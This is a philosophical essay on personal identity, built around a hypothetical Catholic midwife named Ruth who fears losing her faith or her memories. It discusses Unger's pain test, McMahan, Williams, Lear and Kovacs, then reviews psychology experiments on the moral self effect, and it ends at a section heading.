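The Combined Spectrum shows that we can't infer that a person survives a great change just because she would survive each small part of it. It gives little support to the view that the core is essential. That view implies that Ruth is gone once her core is gone, even though she would still have her adult memories and skills and so be a long way from the Napoleon end of the spectrum. And the example of the continuing agony does not depend on dividing the change into small steps, since the pain would still go on if the surgeon flipped all the switches at once.

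### What Unger thinks has to last

If Ruth would be right to fear the pain after losing her core, something else about her must continue. Peter Unger thinks it is her basic capacities, which Stone summarises in *Why There Still Are No People* as the capacities for consciousness, memory and low-level reasoning. Ruth could lose all the memories and values that make up her distinctive psychology, manage only very simple thoughts, and still have these capacities.

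But the stranger in the next hospital bed has these capacities too, and she is not Ruth. So Unger adds a second condition, that some physical thing must carry Ruth's capacities without a break from now until then. In practice this is her brain, which keeps them while she is asleep. Its material can change, but only gradually. Rovane explains that, for Unger, a working mind needs time to assimilate new parts. Unlike a ship, which can survive being taken apart and put back together, a person cannot survive a complete interruption of her capacity to function. In *The Survival of the Sentient*, Unger (2000) imagines a dog whose neurons are replaced over a year by inorganic parts that do the same work, and he thinks the dog would survive.

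Unger uses what he calls the Avoidance of Future Great Pain Test to find out what we believe about such cases. You choose, from purely selfish concern, whether to suffer considerable pain before some process begins or have the person who emerges from it suffer far worse pain. If you would take the earlier pain, you apparently believe that you will be that person.

The test gives sensible results in easy cases. If a surgeon is going to replace your heart with a plastic pump, you would accept some pain now to spare the patient torture afterwards. Unger then imagines that you and an exactly similar twin exchange brains. You would accept the pain to spare the person with your brain, but not to spare the person with your old body and your twin's brain. As a check, he adds a second test in which you must choose which of the two people will be in agony. Again, you would protect the one with your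 brain.

### Testing Ruth

Suppose Ruth can choose to have an hour of labour pains this afternoon, without pain relief. If she refuses, the woman who wakes up after tomorrow's operation will have ten hours of them.

First, suppose the operation will remove only Ruth's memories, including the most cherished. She would surely still accept the hour. People can wake up from an accident in great pain and with no idea who they are, and nobody faces that prospect calmly.

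Next, suppose it will also remove her values, leaving a selfish woman with no faith and no concern for Ruth's children. Ruth might find her contemptible and say that she deserves the ten hours. But people can despise themselves, so a refusal for that reason wouldn't show that Ruth thinks the woman is someone else. The test concerns only Ruth's selfish choice, and it is hard to see how losing her faith would give her a selfish reason to prefer the ten hours.

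Ruth's kindness could also distort the result. She has spent her working life easing other women's pain, and might accept an hour of pain to spare a stranger ten hours. To find out whether she is acting from self-concern, we would need to know whether she would do the same for the woman in the next bed.

The operation might instead destroy Ruth's ability to reason but leave her able to feel. In *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*, DeGrazia (2003) points out that we can imagine, and fear, becoming profoundly demented. If Ruth fears the pain in this case too, her fear extends to a future in which she lacks reasoning, one of the basic capacities on Unger's list.

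Finally, suppose the operation will destroy consciousness itself. The test no longer works, because there will be no later pain for Ruth to prevent, so Unger extends the story. After the upper part of Ruth's brain has died, and while her body is still breathing, doctors replace the dead part with a new one, made of different matter but exactly like the old one in its last working moments. The woman who wakes up can feel pain. Unger thinks Ruth would not accept the hour to spare her, because the woman's mind, though exactly similar, is a new one. He takes this to show that Ruth does not believe she would be whoever inherits her living body.

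This result is less secure than the others. The woman will wake up in Ruth's body and ask for Ruth's children, and plenty of people in Ruth's position would hesitate. Even if Ruth is sure, her choice is about the woman with the new brain, not the unconscious patient who was there before. Unger argues that if Ruth had survived as the patient, it would be absurd for her to stop existing when she was given a mind. An animalist would agree and say that the patient and the woman are both Ruth, whatever she chose. In his 1990 book, Unger left open whether he had ever existed without any capacity for thought or feeling, but by 2000 he had decided that he had not.

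### Existing with less reason to care

Jeff McMahan agrees that a person does not need her core to survive, but he also allows that she might have less reason to care about her future without it. According to his Embodied Mind Account, we are minds, and each of us lasts as long as enough of the same brain can still produce consciousness. Oyowe explains that McMahan separates three ways in which a brain can continue:

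- It continues physically if its matter stays the same or changes gradually.
- It continues functionally if it keeps the basic psychological capacities, especially consciousness.
- It continues organisationally if it keeps the particular structures that underlie memories, beliefs and character.

Ruth needs the first two to survive, but not the third.

McMahan treats self-concern separately from identity. In *Cloning, killing, and identity* (1999), he argues that the physical and functional continuity of the brain is enough to make at least a little self-concern rational. Like Parfit, he thinks that how much more is rational depends partly on psychological connectedness. He uses this to explain why a late foetus has only a weak interest in its own future. He thinks it is the same individual as the adult it may become and has a whole life to lose, but has hardly any psychological links with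 that adult. *Permissible Killing* describes his strategy as relocating the force of the intuitions that favour the psychological view. On this reading, they explain how much reason Ruth has to care about the later woman, but not whether that woman is Ruth.

Ruth could pass Unger's test with only a fifth of her usual concern, because the test sets a moderate pain against a far greater one. Suppose she gives her own pain today a weight of 1. She then has a selfish reason to accept one hour of pain to prevent ten for the later woman if she gives the later woman's pain a weight greater than 0.1. If losing her core reduced that weight to 0.2, she would still accept the hour, because the ten later hours would count as two. But she would refuse if the later woman faced only four hours, which would count as 0.8.

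Williams might doubt that the weight should fall at all, because the later woman's pain would be just as bad as Ruth's. McMahan's view is easier to accept about good things. Ruth may see little point in saving for a holiday that only a woman without her memories or tastes would enjoy, yet still dread that woman's pain. But the woman either is Ruth or is not, so if losing the core affects our concern for future pleasures more than for future pains, we can't simply infer from either concern whether someone will exist.

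DeGrazia largely accepts McMahan's account of what we have reason to care about, but rejects his account of what we are. A brain can still exist in a corpse after losing any capacity for consciousness, but a mind in McMahan's sense cannot. So the mind is not simply the brain, and DeGrazia thinks McMahan has no plausible account of what else it could be.

### Habit, duplicates and a three-second gap

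Ruth's fear might also be a habit. Every dreaded pain that did come came to someone with her body, her brain and most of her memories. These have always gone together, so her experience could not have taught her which of them should make her fear a future pain. When a philosopher imagines them separated and tells her "you will be in agony", she may be afraid only because she has always been afraid when she expected pain. DeGrazia suspects that we make a similar mistake in our reactions to brain transplants, assuming that we go wherever our mental lives go because we identify so strongly with them.

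McMahan expects that self-concern will normally coincide with identity, but a habit formed in ordinary life would normally coincide with it too. His expectation therefore doesn't settle whether self-concern is still a good guide when a surgeon has erased everything Ruth values.

P. F. Strawson accepted Unger's account of the nature of personal identity but disagreed with what he took to be Unger's view of its value. He said he would rather be succeeded by a numerically different person with exactly similar memories and abilities than survive with his own severely impaired. He thought many others would agree. Ruth might well agree, since her duplicate would love her children, and she might not know them if she survived with such an impairment.

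Strawson's preference is compatible with Unger's account of survival, since Strawson takes it for granted that the impaired man would be himself and the duplicate would not. He could also accept an hour of pain to spare the impaired man ten hours of it. So the pain test leaves out much of what people want from the future, and someone can prefer a future in which he doesn't exist.

Stone uses Unger's own test against him. He imagines that radiation treatment for a brain tumour so disrupts the upper part of his brain that for three seconds it has no more capacity for thought than his liver. The cells stay alive, and a computer then puts their molecules back exactly as they were. For those three seconds nothing carries his basic capacities, so Unger's condition is not met. Yet Stone says he would accept considerable pain before the treatment to save the patient from torture afterwards, because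 he would regard the patient's life as a continuation of his own.

Unger could insist that the old mind ended during the gap and a new one began. But then Stone's willingness to accept the pain would rest on a mistake about who was going to suffer, and Unger could no longer be confident in the test. If Stone is not mistaken, a person can survive a short interruption in her basic capacities, and Unger has to give up his condition.

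Stone then changes the story so that the computer can restore his brain from either of two sets of instructions. It made one by recording his brain just before the treatment. It generated the other at random a year ago, and the two are identical by an extraordinary coincidence. With the random set, no chain of causes connects his old personality with the new one. Stone argues that if identity isn't what matters, it would be irrational to care which set the computer uses, because the molecules will end up in the same places. Only the thought that the later patient might not be him could stop him accepting pain for that patient's sake. He concludes that if identity isn't what matters in survival, nothing is.

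That is too quick, since someone might reasonably care whether his memories came from his own life. But Stone is right that people take the test by asking whether the later person will be them. If Ruth accepts the hour because she already believes that the later woman is Ruth, her choice shows what she believes but gives no further reason to think it true.

### What the test measures

Unger often qualifies his claim, saying that the test shows who we will be "as far as you know or believe". To infer from Ruth's choice that she survives, we have to assume that her selfish concern reveals a belief about who the later woman is, and that this belief is true. Rovane complains that philosophers have been slow to see that they need to explain why self-concern and identity should go together. Until someone does, the test measures Ruth's concern about pain and gives only indirect evidence about whether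 she will still exist.

That evidence still counts against the view that her core is essential. Someone who holds that view usually relies on her conviction that without her faith or her love for her children she would be gone. If she would also pay, for purely selfish reasons, to keep the later woman out of pain, then her convictions conflict, and she needs an argument for trusting the first.

The test is much less informative about the basic capacities. It relies on the threat of future pain, so it can only apply to someone who can feel pain. It was therefore bound to make consciousness look essential, and it can't show whether Ruth could still exist, as an animalist believes, without being able to feel anything.

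## What the thought "I would have died" shows

Suppose that Ruth nearly lost her faith at forty, after a friend died in childbirth. She recovered it, and at sixty-four she says of that year, "If I had lost it, I would have died." She is sincere, and she doesn't mean that grief would have stopped her heart. She could mean any of four things:

- She would have ceased to exist.
- What matters in survival would have gone, so she would have had no reason to care about the woman who was left in the way she cares about herself.
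- She would have had no reason to go on living.
- She could no longer have acted as an agent, because nothing would have seemed to her a reason to do one thing rather than another.

Each claim needs different evidence. To show that she would have ceased to exist, Ruth needs an argument about what sort of thing she is, and the strength of her feeling isn't one. To show that she would have had no reason for self-concern, she has to explain why the later woman's toothache need not have worried her beforehand, and the pain test suggests that it would have. Whether she would have had a reason to live depends on how much of her life rested on her faith and on what could have replaced it. Her sister could have found out whether she was still able to act by watching her. If the woman without faith had made a plan on Monday and carried it out on Friday, she would still have been an agent.

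Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that gives anyone who enters it an endless supply of the experiences she wants. Savage supposes that a person's mental life would continue without a break in the machine, with each state depending on earlier ones. She thinks many of us would still recoil from going in, and would see it as a fate in many ways like death. She concludes that what matters in survival depends partly on the world outside a person's mind.

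Savage's conclusion relies on her definition of what matters as whatever preserves what a person values about her present self and so lets her identify with someone in the future. Ruth values being a person who looks after others, and in the machine she would only seem to do so. But if she learned that the machine was faulty and would soon produce agony, she would be afraid to go in, so her self-concern would still extend to the woman inside. Her horror at the machine is better evidence that she would find nothing there worth living for than it is for Savage's conclusion.

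### What keeps a person going

Ruth wants a new winter coat, but only because she expects to be alive in the winter. Bernard Williams called desires like this conditional. If Ruth were wondering whether to go on living, wanting a coat would not help her decide, but wanting to see her daughter through a difficult pregnancy might. Williams called a desire categorical if it does not depend on the assumption that the person will be alive, and so can give them a reason to go on living.

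Williams used the term "ground projects" for categorical desires that matter enough to organise a life. According to Adrian Piper's *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a ground project is closely bound up with a person's existence, gives his life meaning, carries him forward into the future, and may conflict radically with morality. It need not be selfish, and can require self-sacrifice or consist largely of involvement with one other person. Ruth's faith and her love for her children would both qualify.

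People with ground projects may hardly notice them. Bernard Williams wrote in *Persons, Character and Morality* that one good sign that a life has a point is that "the question of its point does not arise". Ruth went to Mass for most of her life without asking what she would do if she stopped believing. She first asked when she was forty and grieving, a bad time to judge what else she might have lived for.

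Williams thought that a person whose ground project fails may feel that he might as well have died. He did not think the person would have to kill himself, since other things, or just the hope of them, might keep him going. Categorical desires support the thought "I might as well have died", but not the stronger thought "I would have died".

His own best-known example shows why. Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, has lived for 342 years by taking an elixir. She has done everything someone like her could want to do, and is so bored that she refuses another dose and dies. If she had ceased to exist when her last categorical desire faded, she could not have refused the dose. A person can ask whether to go on living only if she is alive and thinks the future in question would be hers.

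Ground projects are also about something other than the person who has them. Ruth wants her children to flourish, even after her death. If she held on to her love for them because she would otherwise cease to exist, her love would start to look like self-preservation. Moland (2008), in *Commitments of a Divided Self*, makes a similar objection to Korsgaard's claim that an obligation is always a reaction to a threatened loss of identity. Moland considers a man who saves his drowning wife. Perhaps he couldn't live with himself if he let her drown, but his wife would hope that he had a better reason for saving her. Korsgaard could reply that the threat explains why the obligation binds him, even if he doesn't have it in mind. Still, describing the loss of a love as the lover's death leaves out the person who is loved, and Ruth would mind most about her children.

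### A minister and a chief

In John Updike's novel *In the Beauty of the Lilies*, the Presbyterian minister Clarence Wilmot loses his faith, as Ruth nearly did. He is standing in his New Jersey rectory on a hot day, wondering whether to take off his jacket, when he feels "the last particles of his faith" leave him. Afterwards he can't comfort the dying, and his voice fails in the middle of sermons. He leaves the ministry and works in a department store until it lays him off, then sells encyclopedias door to door. He dies of tuberculosis soon after.

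According to Moland, Clarence has in a real sense stopped being the man he was. He has certainly lost most of what he lived for. His power to act is damaged but not destroyed, since he persuades his wife and superiors that his faith has gone, gives up his post and finds other work. And he plainly still exists. He finds it extraordinary that his handwriting hasn't changed. He blames his father for pushing him into the Church, and goes back over his years at the seminary looking for his first doubts. He takes it for granted that he was that student, and Updike gives the reader no reason to disagree.

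A novel is evidence only of what we find believable. Updike also takes away Clarence's profession, income, standing and finally his health, so we can't tell how much of his misery comes from losing his faith. A minister who lost his faith and then found work he enjoyed might have been a less gloomy example.

Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people of Montana, saw his way of life end while his values stayed with him. As a young man he had won honours in war by "counting coup", which included striking an armed enemy and getting away. By the mid-1880s the buffalo had gone, the Crow were living on a reservation, and the United States government had stopped the fighting between tribes. Near the end of his life he told his story to the writer Frank Linderman, but he would say very little about the years after the buffalo disappeared. He said that his people's hearts had fallen to the ground, and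 that after that "nothing happened".

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear asks what Plenty Coups could have meant by saying that nothing happened, since a great deal did. Plenty Coups farmed, went to Washington to defend his people's land, and urged young Crow to get an education. Lear suggests that the Crow had understood nearly everything they did by its connection with hunting and war. Even cooking a meal helped prepare people for one or the other. Once nobody could hunt buffalo or count coup, a man could no longer do anything brave or cowardly in the old sense, and as a Crow warrior he had nothing left to plan. Lear describes this as the death of a kind of subject, a person who understands his own actions in Crow terms.

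Lear offers this only as a possible meaning of the words. Linderman was working through an interpreter, and an old man may have simpler reasons for not wanting to discuss decades of defeat. If Lear is right, though, Plenty Coups comes much closer than Clarence to the thought that one can no longer act as an agent. Many kinds of action had become impossible, but he could still act in other ways, sometimes using the old symbols. In 1921 he laid his coup stick and war bonnet on the tomb of the Unknown Soldier.

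His case differs from Ruth's because the core of the person was largely intact. He still remembered the old life and still admired courage, but the world had changed. If someone can feel that his life is over without losing any of the values and memories he thinks make him who he is, the feeling is not a reliable sign that he has lost them. It is even less reliable as a sign that losing them would be fatal.

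Korsgaard once gave an argument that might seem to turn a failure of agency into a failure to exist. She wrote that "you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead". Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. To have long-term relationships and projects, we must have, or construct, an identity that spans a significant stretch of time.
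2. We do have such relationships and projects.
3. So we must have, or construct, an identity that spans a significant stretch of time.

Anomaly replies that the first step is plausible only if the stretch can be much shorter than a lifetime. A friendship can last for several months, and a rewarding project for a few weeks. So the argument doesn't show that projects hold a whole life together, or that a person ends when her projects do. To plan for Friday, Ruth has to expect to be around then, but dropping the plan on Wednesday doesn't mean she won't be.

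### Afraid before, content afterwards

Suppose that Ruth did lose her faith at forty, and at fifty she is glad. She no longer worries about hell, she has made new friends, and she spends her Sundays walking. She says she had thought that losing her faith would kill her, but she survived it.

Ruth's gladness is no evidence that she continued to exist. If she had ceased to exist and a new woman had taken over her body and memories, the new woman would also say "here I am" and be just as pleased. We have other reasons to think that the woman on the walk is Ruth.

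If at forty she predicted that she would find nothing to live for, she was wrong. People who dread a loss tend to picture it happening overnight, with nothing to replace what they lose. Moland points out that many commitments fade gradually, as when one cause gives way to another that seems more urgent, or a new romance leaves less time for an old friend. By the time the old commitment has gone, something else has often already replaced it.

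But at forty Ruth may have been making a judgement, not a prediction. She may have thought that a life without God would be worse, however pleasant. Her contentment at fifty does not refute that. Parfit's Russian is no doubt content with his estates too, and that does not show his younger self was wrong to want to give them away. If a drug made Ruth stop loving her children and feel cheerful about it, her saying she was happy would reassure nobody, because the drug would have removed the concern that might have let her see what was wrong.

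So it matters how a person came to be content. Her testimony is more credible if she can still say what she lost and why she was afraid of losing it, and if she changed her mind because of something she learned. Schechtman looked for roughly these things in the Russian. Although they are a poor test of whether someone has survived, they are a reasonable way to judge whether to believe her when she says the change was for the better.

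The younger Ruth is not an ideal judge either, since she has never lived without her faith. Lear's account of Plenty Coups illustrates this problem. As a boy, Plenty Coups dreamed that the buffalo vanished and a storm knocked down every tree but the home of the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took the dream to mean that the old life would end and that the Crow could survive by listening and learning. According to Lear, this let him hope for a good future that he did not yet have the concepts to describe. Ruth might have had a hope like that at forty, and it could have kept her going even though she couldn't name anything she would want after losing her faith.

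Philosophers call a choice transformative if it will change the chooser in ways she can't fully imagine beforehand. Hummel (2018), in a thesis also called *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that such a choice can be rational whether or not the person who makes it is the same person who lives with the result. If he is right, Ruth at forty could rationally decide whether to read the books that threaten her faith without first working out whether she would survive losing it.

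At forty, she would have to decide by the values she had then, because she had no others, though she would do well to talk to some people who had stopped believing. At fifty, it is for her to say whether her life is worth living. If she caught pneumonia then, it would be a terrible mistake for a doctor to let her die because she had once said she would rather be dead than an atheist.

### Whether believing it could make it true

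Some philosophers think that people's attitudes help determine whether they survive. Register calls these theories attitude-dependent in *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?*. On these theories, someone today is the same person as someone in the future only if she or her community regards them as the same. Most versions add other requirements, such as a minimum of continuity.

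Register sees several advantages in this approach. If one community steps into teleporters as casually as we board trains, and another thinks that a teleporter kills the traveller and builds a copy, an attitude-dependent theory allows both to be right about themselves. It also allows one patient to survive in a permanent vegetative state and another not to, depending on what each believed. Register thinks this would justify keeping the first on life support, but that we would have no strong moral reason to do the same for the second. But the difference has a simpler explanation. If a patient did not want her body kept alive in that condition, doctors have a reason to respect her wishes whether or not she still exists.

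The obvious difficulty is that people's attitudes conflict. Ruth says she would be gone without her faith, but her choice in the pain test suggests that she expects to be there. Register replies that a person's beliefs about herself belong to a single self-concept, which tends towards unity, and that what she can survive depends on what she would believe if she had fully integrated those beliefs. Some of them rest on others. For instance, someone may think she needs her original body only because she thinks her first-person perspective depends on it. If she came to believe that the perspective could continue without the body, she would stop thinking she needed the body.

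Register's method may well count against Ruth's claim about her faith. Perhaps her only reason for believing that she would have ceased to exist is her belief that she would have had nothing to live for. Once she sees that the second belief doesn't support the first, she may give up the first. In that case her survival would not depend on her faith, even if it did depend on her attitudes.

Kovacs, in *Diachronic Self-making*, offers a conventionalist account, on which what counts as our survival is partly up to us. He assumes that many overlapping things are sitting in Ruth's chair and sharing her thoughts. One began at her birth, another began on her twentieth birthday, and another will end next Tuesday. Her beliefs about herself determine which of these things she refers to when she thinks "I", but they can't make any of them last longer. Roughly, she refers to the one that makes most of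 those beliefs true. Kovacs compares "I" with "now", which can mean a couple of seconds or a whole rainy day, depending on what the speaker has in mind.

Theories like these have to deal with people who hold silly beliefs about their own survival. Suppose Delia says that her haircut on Wednesday will kill her, but she is also nervous about seeing the dentist on Thursday and has booked a holiday for August. Kovacs says that when a person's beliefs are inconsistent, we should go by the largest consistent set and give more weight to beliefs on which many others depend. Delia could not go on holiday in August if she ceased to exist on Wednesday, so her "I" refers to something that will survive the haircut. Register could say that she would give up her belief about the haircut if she thought it through.

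But Delia might be consistent. She cancels the holiday, says goodbye to her friends and stops worrying about the dentist. When the hairdresser promises that she will be fine, she answers that somebody will be, but not her. She has no false beliefs about hair, blood or nerves. Kovacs disregards beliefs that rest on misleading evidence or on a bad response to evidence, but Delia's belief rests on neither. He also discusses a person who has ordinary memories of childhood but believes that he came into existence only twenty years ago, as the continuer of someone else. Kovacs accepts that this person is right about himself, so it seems he would have to accept that Delia is right about herself too.

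He can add that the haircut will not destroy anything that would otherwise have lasted. On his theory, every customer's chair holds something that ends on Wednesday, and Delia is unusual only in using "I" to refer to it. If a friend talked her out of her belief on Tuesday, that would change what she meant by "I" but would not make anything last longer. Ruth's remark about her faith could be literally true in the same way, but then it would give her no more to fear than Delia's remark about her hair gives Delia.

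Register has fewer possible replies. If Delia has integrated her beliefs and still doesn't regard the woman with short hair as herself, she doesn't meet his condition for survival. He could limit the features that a self-concept can make essential, as Savage wanted to do for the lucky toe. But he would have to justify the limit on grounds other than Delia's attitudes, and those grounds would then explain why she survives.

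Attitudes also change. Kovacs imagines someone who steps into a teleporter thinking that she won't survive. The woman who steps out thinks that she has survived. Kovacs holds that both are right, because the first used "I" for something that ended in the machine and the second uses it for something that survived the trip. The second woman's only mistake is thinking that she was wrong beforehand.

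On this theory, Ruth was right at forty that she would not survive losing her faith, and she is right at fifty that she did survive it. Her only mistake is to say, "I was wrong to think it would kill me." That is hard to accept, because it seems the most sensible of the three statements. The theory also implies that there were at least two people where Ruth was at forty. Kovacs accepts this, and admits that it raises awkward questions about what we owe to people who may exist only during a short, dull part of someone else's life.

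Register's appeal to integration doesn't settle the disagreement between the two Ruths either. Integration can reconcile beliefs that one person holds together, but Ruth may have had a coherent view of herself at forty and a different but equally coherent one at fifty. Whether she survived the years in between must have the same answer for both.

Bělohrad (2015), in *Subjective Theories of Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, examines three theories on which a person's identity results from her attitudes to her mental states and actions. He argues that it is unclear what their defenders mean by "personal identity", which for animalists and psychological theorists means numerical identity. Attitudes more plausibly determine what belongs to a person at a given time. In one of Register's examples, a prosthetic limb is part of one wearer's body but only a tool to another, because they relate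 to it differently. Ruth's attitude might make her faith part of her in much the same way, but people survive the loss of a limb, so this would not show that she would die if she lost her faith.

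## What people judge to be essential: the experiments

Locke thought everyone would see that a man with a cobbler's body and a prince's consciousness was the prince. Philosophers often rely on what everyone would say about such cases, and psychologists have begun asking people. What their answers show about survival depends on how they understood the questions.

The early experiments focused on memory. In 2005, Blok, Newman and Rips told people about a man called Jim, who needs a brain transplant after a car accident. In one version the patient's mind is unchanged after the transplant, and in another he has lost his memories. According to Strohminger and Nichols's *The essential moral self* (2014), people were more likely to deny that the patient was still Jim if the contents of his mind had changed than if only the brain tissue had. In a 2010 study, Nichols and Bruno described surgeons moving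 Jim's brain into another man's body. People thought the patient was still Jim if he kept his memories, but not if the surgeons erased them.

Nichols and Bruno also asked about memory in general terms. More than 80 per cent of their participants disagreed that a future person could be them without having any of their memories. Yet when participants read a version of Williams's torture story, most said that they would feel the pain even after losing their characteristic mental traits. Hannah Tierney, who cites both results in *The Subscript View*, thinks they confirm Williams's prediction that our judgements would conflict. Ruth's judgements conflicted in the same way when she said she would be gone without her faith but still paid to spare the later woman pain.

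### The moral self effect

Neither of these studies compared memory with other parts of the mind, so Strohminger and Nichols made the comparison. In their Study 1, 148 Americans read that surgeons in 2049 had replaced the damaged parts of Jim's brain with stock tissue. Each person read one of five endings and rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral. The averages were:

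- 2.3 if the patient thought and acted as before
- 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects
- 3.7 if he had lost his memories
- 3.7 if he had lost all his desires
- 4.8 if he had lost his conscience, and so could not tell right from wrong or be moved by other people's suffering

On average, readers disagreed that the patient was Jim only when he had lost his conscience, and then by less than one point from neutral on a seven-point scale. Readers of the amnesia story leaned slightly towards agreeing that he was Jim. About thirty people read each ending, so the averages are rough, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the ratings for losing a conscience and those for losing memories or desires.

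Participants also explained their answers. Of those who read that Jim had lost his conscience, 61 per cent wrote that morality is what gives a person his identity. Only 34 per cent of those who read the amnesia story wrote this about memory. One of them argued that Jim would have a different character because he would have forgotten everything he had ever learned. But in the story, he otherwise thought and acted as before. If many readers imagined additional changes like this, their ratings don't measure what they thought of losing memory alone.

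In Study 2, 209 people imagined pills that each remove a single trait and affect nothing else. They used a slider to rate how much a person would change, from 0 ("They're the same person as before") to 100 ("They're completely different now"). In Study 5, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had not seen for forty years, and rated how much various changes would alter his "true self". In both studies, people gave the highest ratings to changes in moral traits.

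| Kind of trait | Study 2: change after the pill | Study 5: change to the friend's true self |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |
| Basic cognition | not included | 38.1 |

In Studies 3 and 4, which were about souls and reincarnation, moral traits also came first. Psychologists now call this pattern the moral self effect. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) report in *The moral self and moral duties* that others have found it in children aged eight to ten, and in adults thinking about themselves, a friend or a stranger. In *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, Feldman and Wong (2025) successfully replicated the 2014 work and extended it by comparing morality with ideology and religion.

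### Which memories and which morals

The averages depend on which items they include. The memory score in Study 2 combines six items: traumatic memories (65.5), cherished memories of time spent with parents (53.4), knowledge of maths (44.5), playing the piano (29.5), memories of commuting to work (21.7) and riding a bike (20.4). The traumatic and cherished memories average 59.5, just below the 60.7 for moral traits. So people rated moral traits above memory in general, but not clearly above the memories that matter most to a person.

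Ruth's memory of the wet Tuesday behind the tractor would presumably score about as low as other memories of commuting. People thought that losing such memories would change someone less than no longer being short-sighted (32.0). Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter in people's judgements to the extent that they are connected with personal relationships. Two of their other items support this. People gave 69.0 to losing the ability to recognise loved ones, but only 18.9 to losing the ability to recognise celebrities.

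Of the other items on Ruth's list, losing empathy for the suffering of others scored 64.3. Religious piety scored 52.1, the lowest of the twelve moral traits and slightly below the cherished memories. That score may be too low for a faith like Ruth's, which shapes most of her week, because participants rated piety in people they knew nothing else about.

The studies provide very little evidence about Ruth's ability to think. The basic cognition items in Study 5 are mild changes, such as a shorter attention span (44.6) or more trouble learning new skills (37.6). Nobody in the stories loses the ability to reason or to be conscious. The Jim who has lost all his desires comes closest to losing one of Unger's basic capacities, because it is hard to see how a man who wants nothing could form an intention. But in the story he otherwise acts as he always did, which is hard to imagine.

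### Why morality comes out on top

In Study 1, Jim lost his whole ability to make moral judgements, whereas Ruth's sense of right and wrong also includes particular convictions. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) compared moral beliefs that nearly everyone shares with ones that people argue about, and found that people expect a change in a shared belief to alter someone's identity more. People also expect the loss of a shared belief to do more damage to relationships, which helps to explain the difference (Heiphetz, 2018).

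This makes sense given how moral beliefs affect relationships. Ruth and her sister would find it harder to get along if Ruth changed her mind about capital punishment, but her sister would stop seeing her if Ruth no longer thought murder was wrong. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that one of our main reasons for telling people apart is to keep track of whom we can trust, so we would pay most attention to changes in moral character.

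However, the finding does not support the view that the core of a person is essential to her. As a Catholic midwife, Ruth might regard her view of abortion as central to who she is, and never have thought about her belief that murder is wrong. The experiments also do not support Parfit's suggestion that links should count for more if they distinguish one person from another. Nearly everyone has some empathy, yet people rate losing it as a much greater change than losing a taste for rock music. In Study 5, the rarer people thought a change was, the less they thought it affected the friend's true self.

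*Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept* proposes instead that people attach most importance to the features they think are causally connected with many others. People who think Ruth's conscience explains her choice of work, her friendships and how she raised her children will expect all of these to change if she loses it. On this explanation, morality has no special status, and another trait could matter as much in a life organised around it.

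*The Aesthetic Self* gives some evidence of this. Each participant said how important one area of life was to them, then considered a single change in it. Changes in taste in music or art had an effect similar to that of moral changes. Being asked about importance first may have made participants take taste more seriously than they otherwise would. But rating sixty-two traits on one page may equally have made the participants in Study 2 take it less seriously, because musical preferences look trivial next to psychopathy.

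### Changing for the worse

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. He had been responsible and even-tempered, but afterwards he was impulsive and rude, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". In 2015 Kevin Tobia gave people one of two fictional versions of the story, in which Phineas was either a kind man who became cruel after the accident or a cruel man who became kind. Participants then read that two observers, Art and Bart, disagreed about him. Art thought Phineas was the same person but had changed, while Bart thought the original Phineas no longer existed and the man after the accident was someone else. Participants sided with Bart more when Phineas had become cruel.

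Schwenkler and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same asymmetry. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Art) to 7 (strong agreement with Bart), the average was 3.32 when Phineas became cruel and 2.65 when he became kind. Both averages, like Tobia's, were on Art's side of the midpoint, so the typical participant thought Phineas had survived in either case but was less sure when he had become cruel.

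The asymmetry also varies in size. In an experiment reported in *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, people rated how much a man's identity had changed. The average rating was 79.8 when he became bad and 76.3 when he became good. Becoming bad counted as a greater change only when he did not endorse the change; when he did, its direction made no difference. The effect of endorsement was small but consistent with Frankfurt's emphasis on it.

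The pill study does not fit the idea that people who improve stay the same. The pill that removes psychopathy, which is surely an improvement, had the highest score for any moral trait, 73.6. The pill that removes empathy scored 64.3. Study 5 found a modest difference in the expected direction. The seven changes for the worse, such as becoming cruel or racist, averaged about 65, and the other seven moral changes, such as becoming honest or forgiving, about 60.

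The usual explanation of the asymmetry is that people believe everyone has a "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of a person, and assume that it is good. They think a cruel man's true self has emerged if he becomes kind, but that a kind man's has been covered up or destroyed if he becomes cruel. Newman, Bloom and Knobe published evidence for this in 2014. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of their studies with 803 Americans, compared with 130 and 201 people in the originals.

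Lee and Feldman's participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in neutral ways, such as coming to prefer a different kind of computer. They rated how true each person was now being to the deepest part of themselves on a nine-point scale. The averages were 6.8 for good changes, 5.7 for neutral ones and 5.2 for bad ones. The effect appeared again but was smaller than in the original study. The kind of change accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings, compared with 33% in the original. When participants had to say whether a change came from the true self, the figures were 20% and 39%.

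When a police officer changed for the better, 79 per cent attributed the change to the officer's true self, compared with 50 per cent when the officer changed for the worse. The pattern was reversed for a boss, with 44 per cent attributing a change for the better to the boss's true self and 59 per cent attributing a change for the worse to it.

Politics had a much larger effect than in the original study (0.35 against 0.04). Liberals were more willing to see a true self emerging when someone moved towards liberal values (6.1) than towards conservative ones (4.9). Conservatives showed the reverse pattern, giving 6.6 to moves towards conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious, and 5.6 to moves towards liberal ones. If Ruth's existence depended on the continuation of this true self, whether she survived a change in her politics would depend on the politics of the people judging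 her.

### Similar, or the same?

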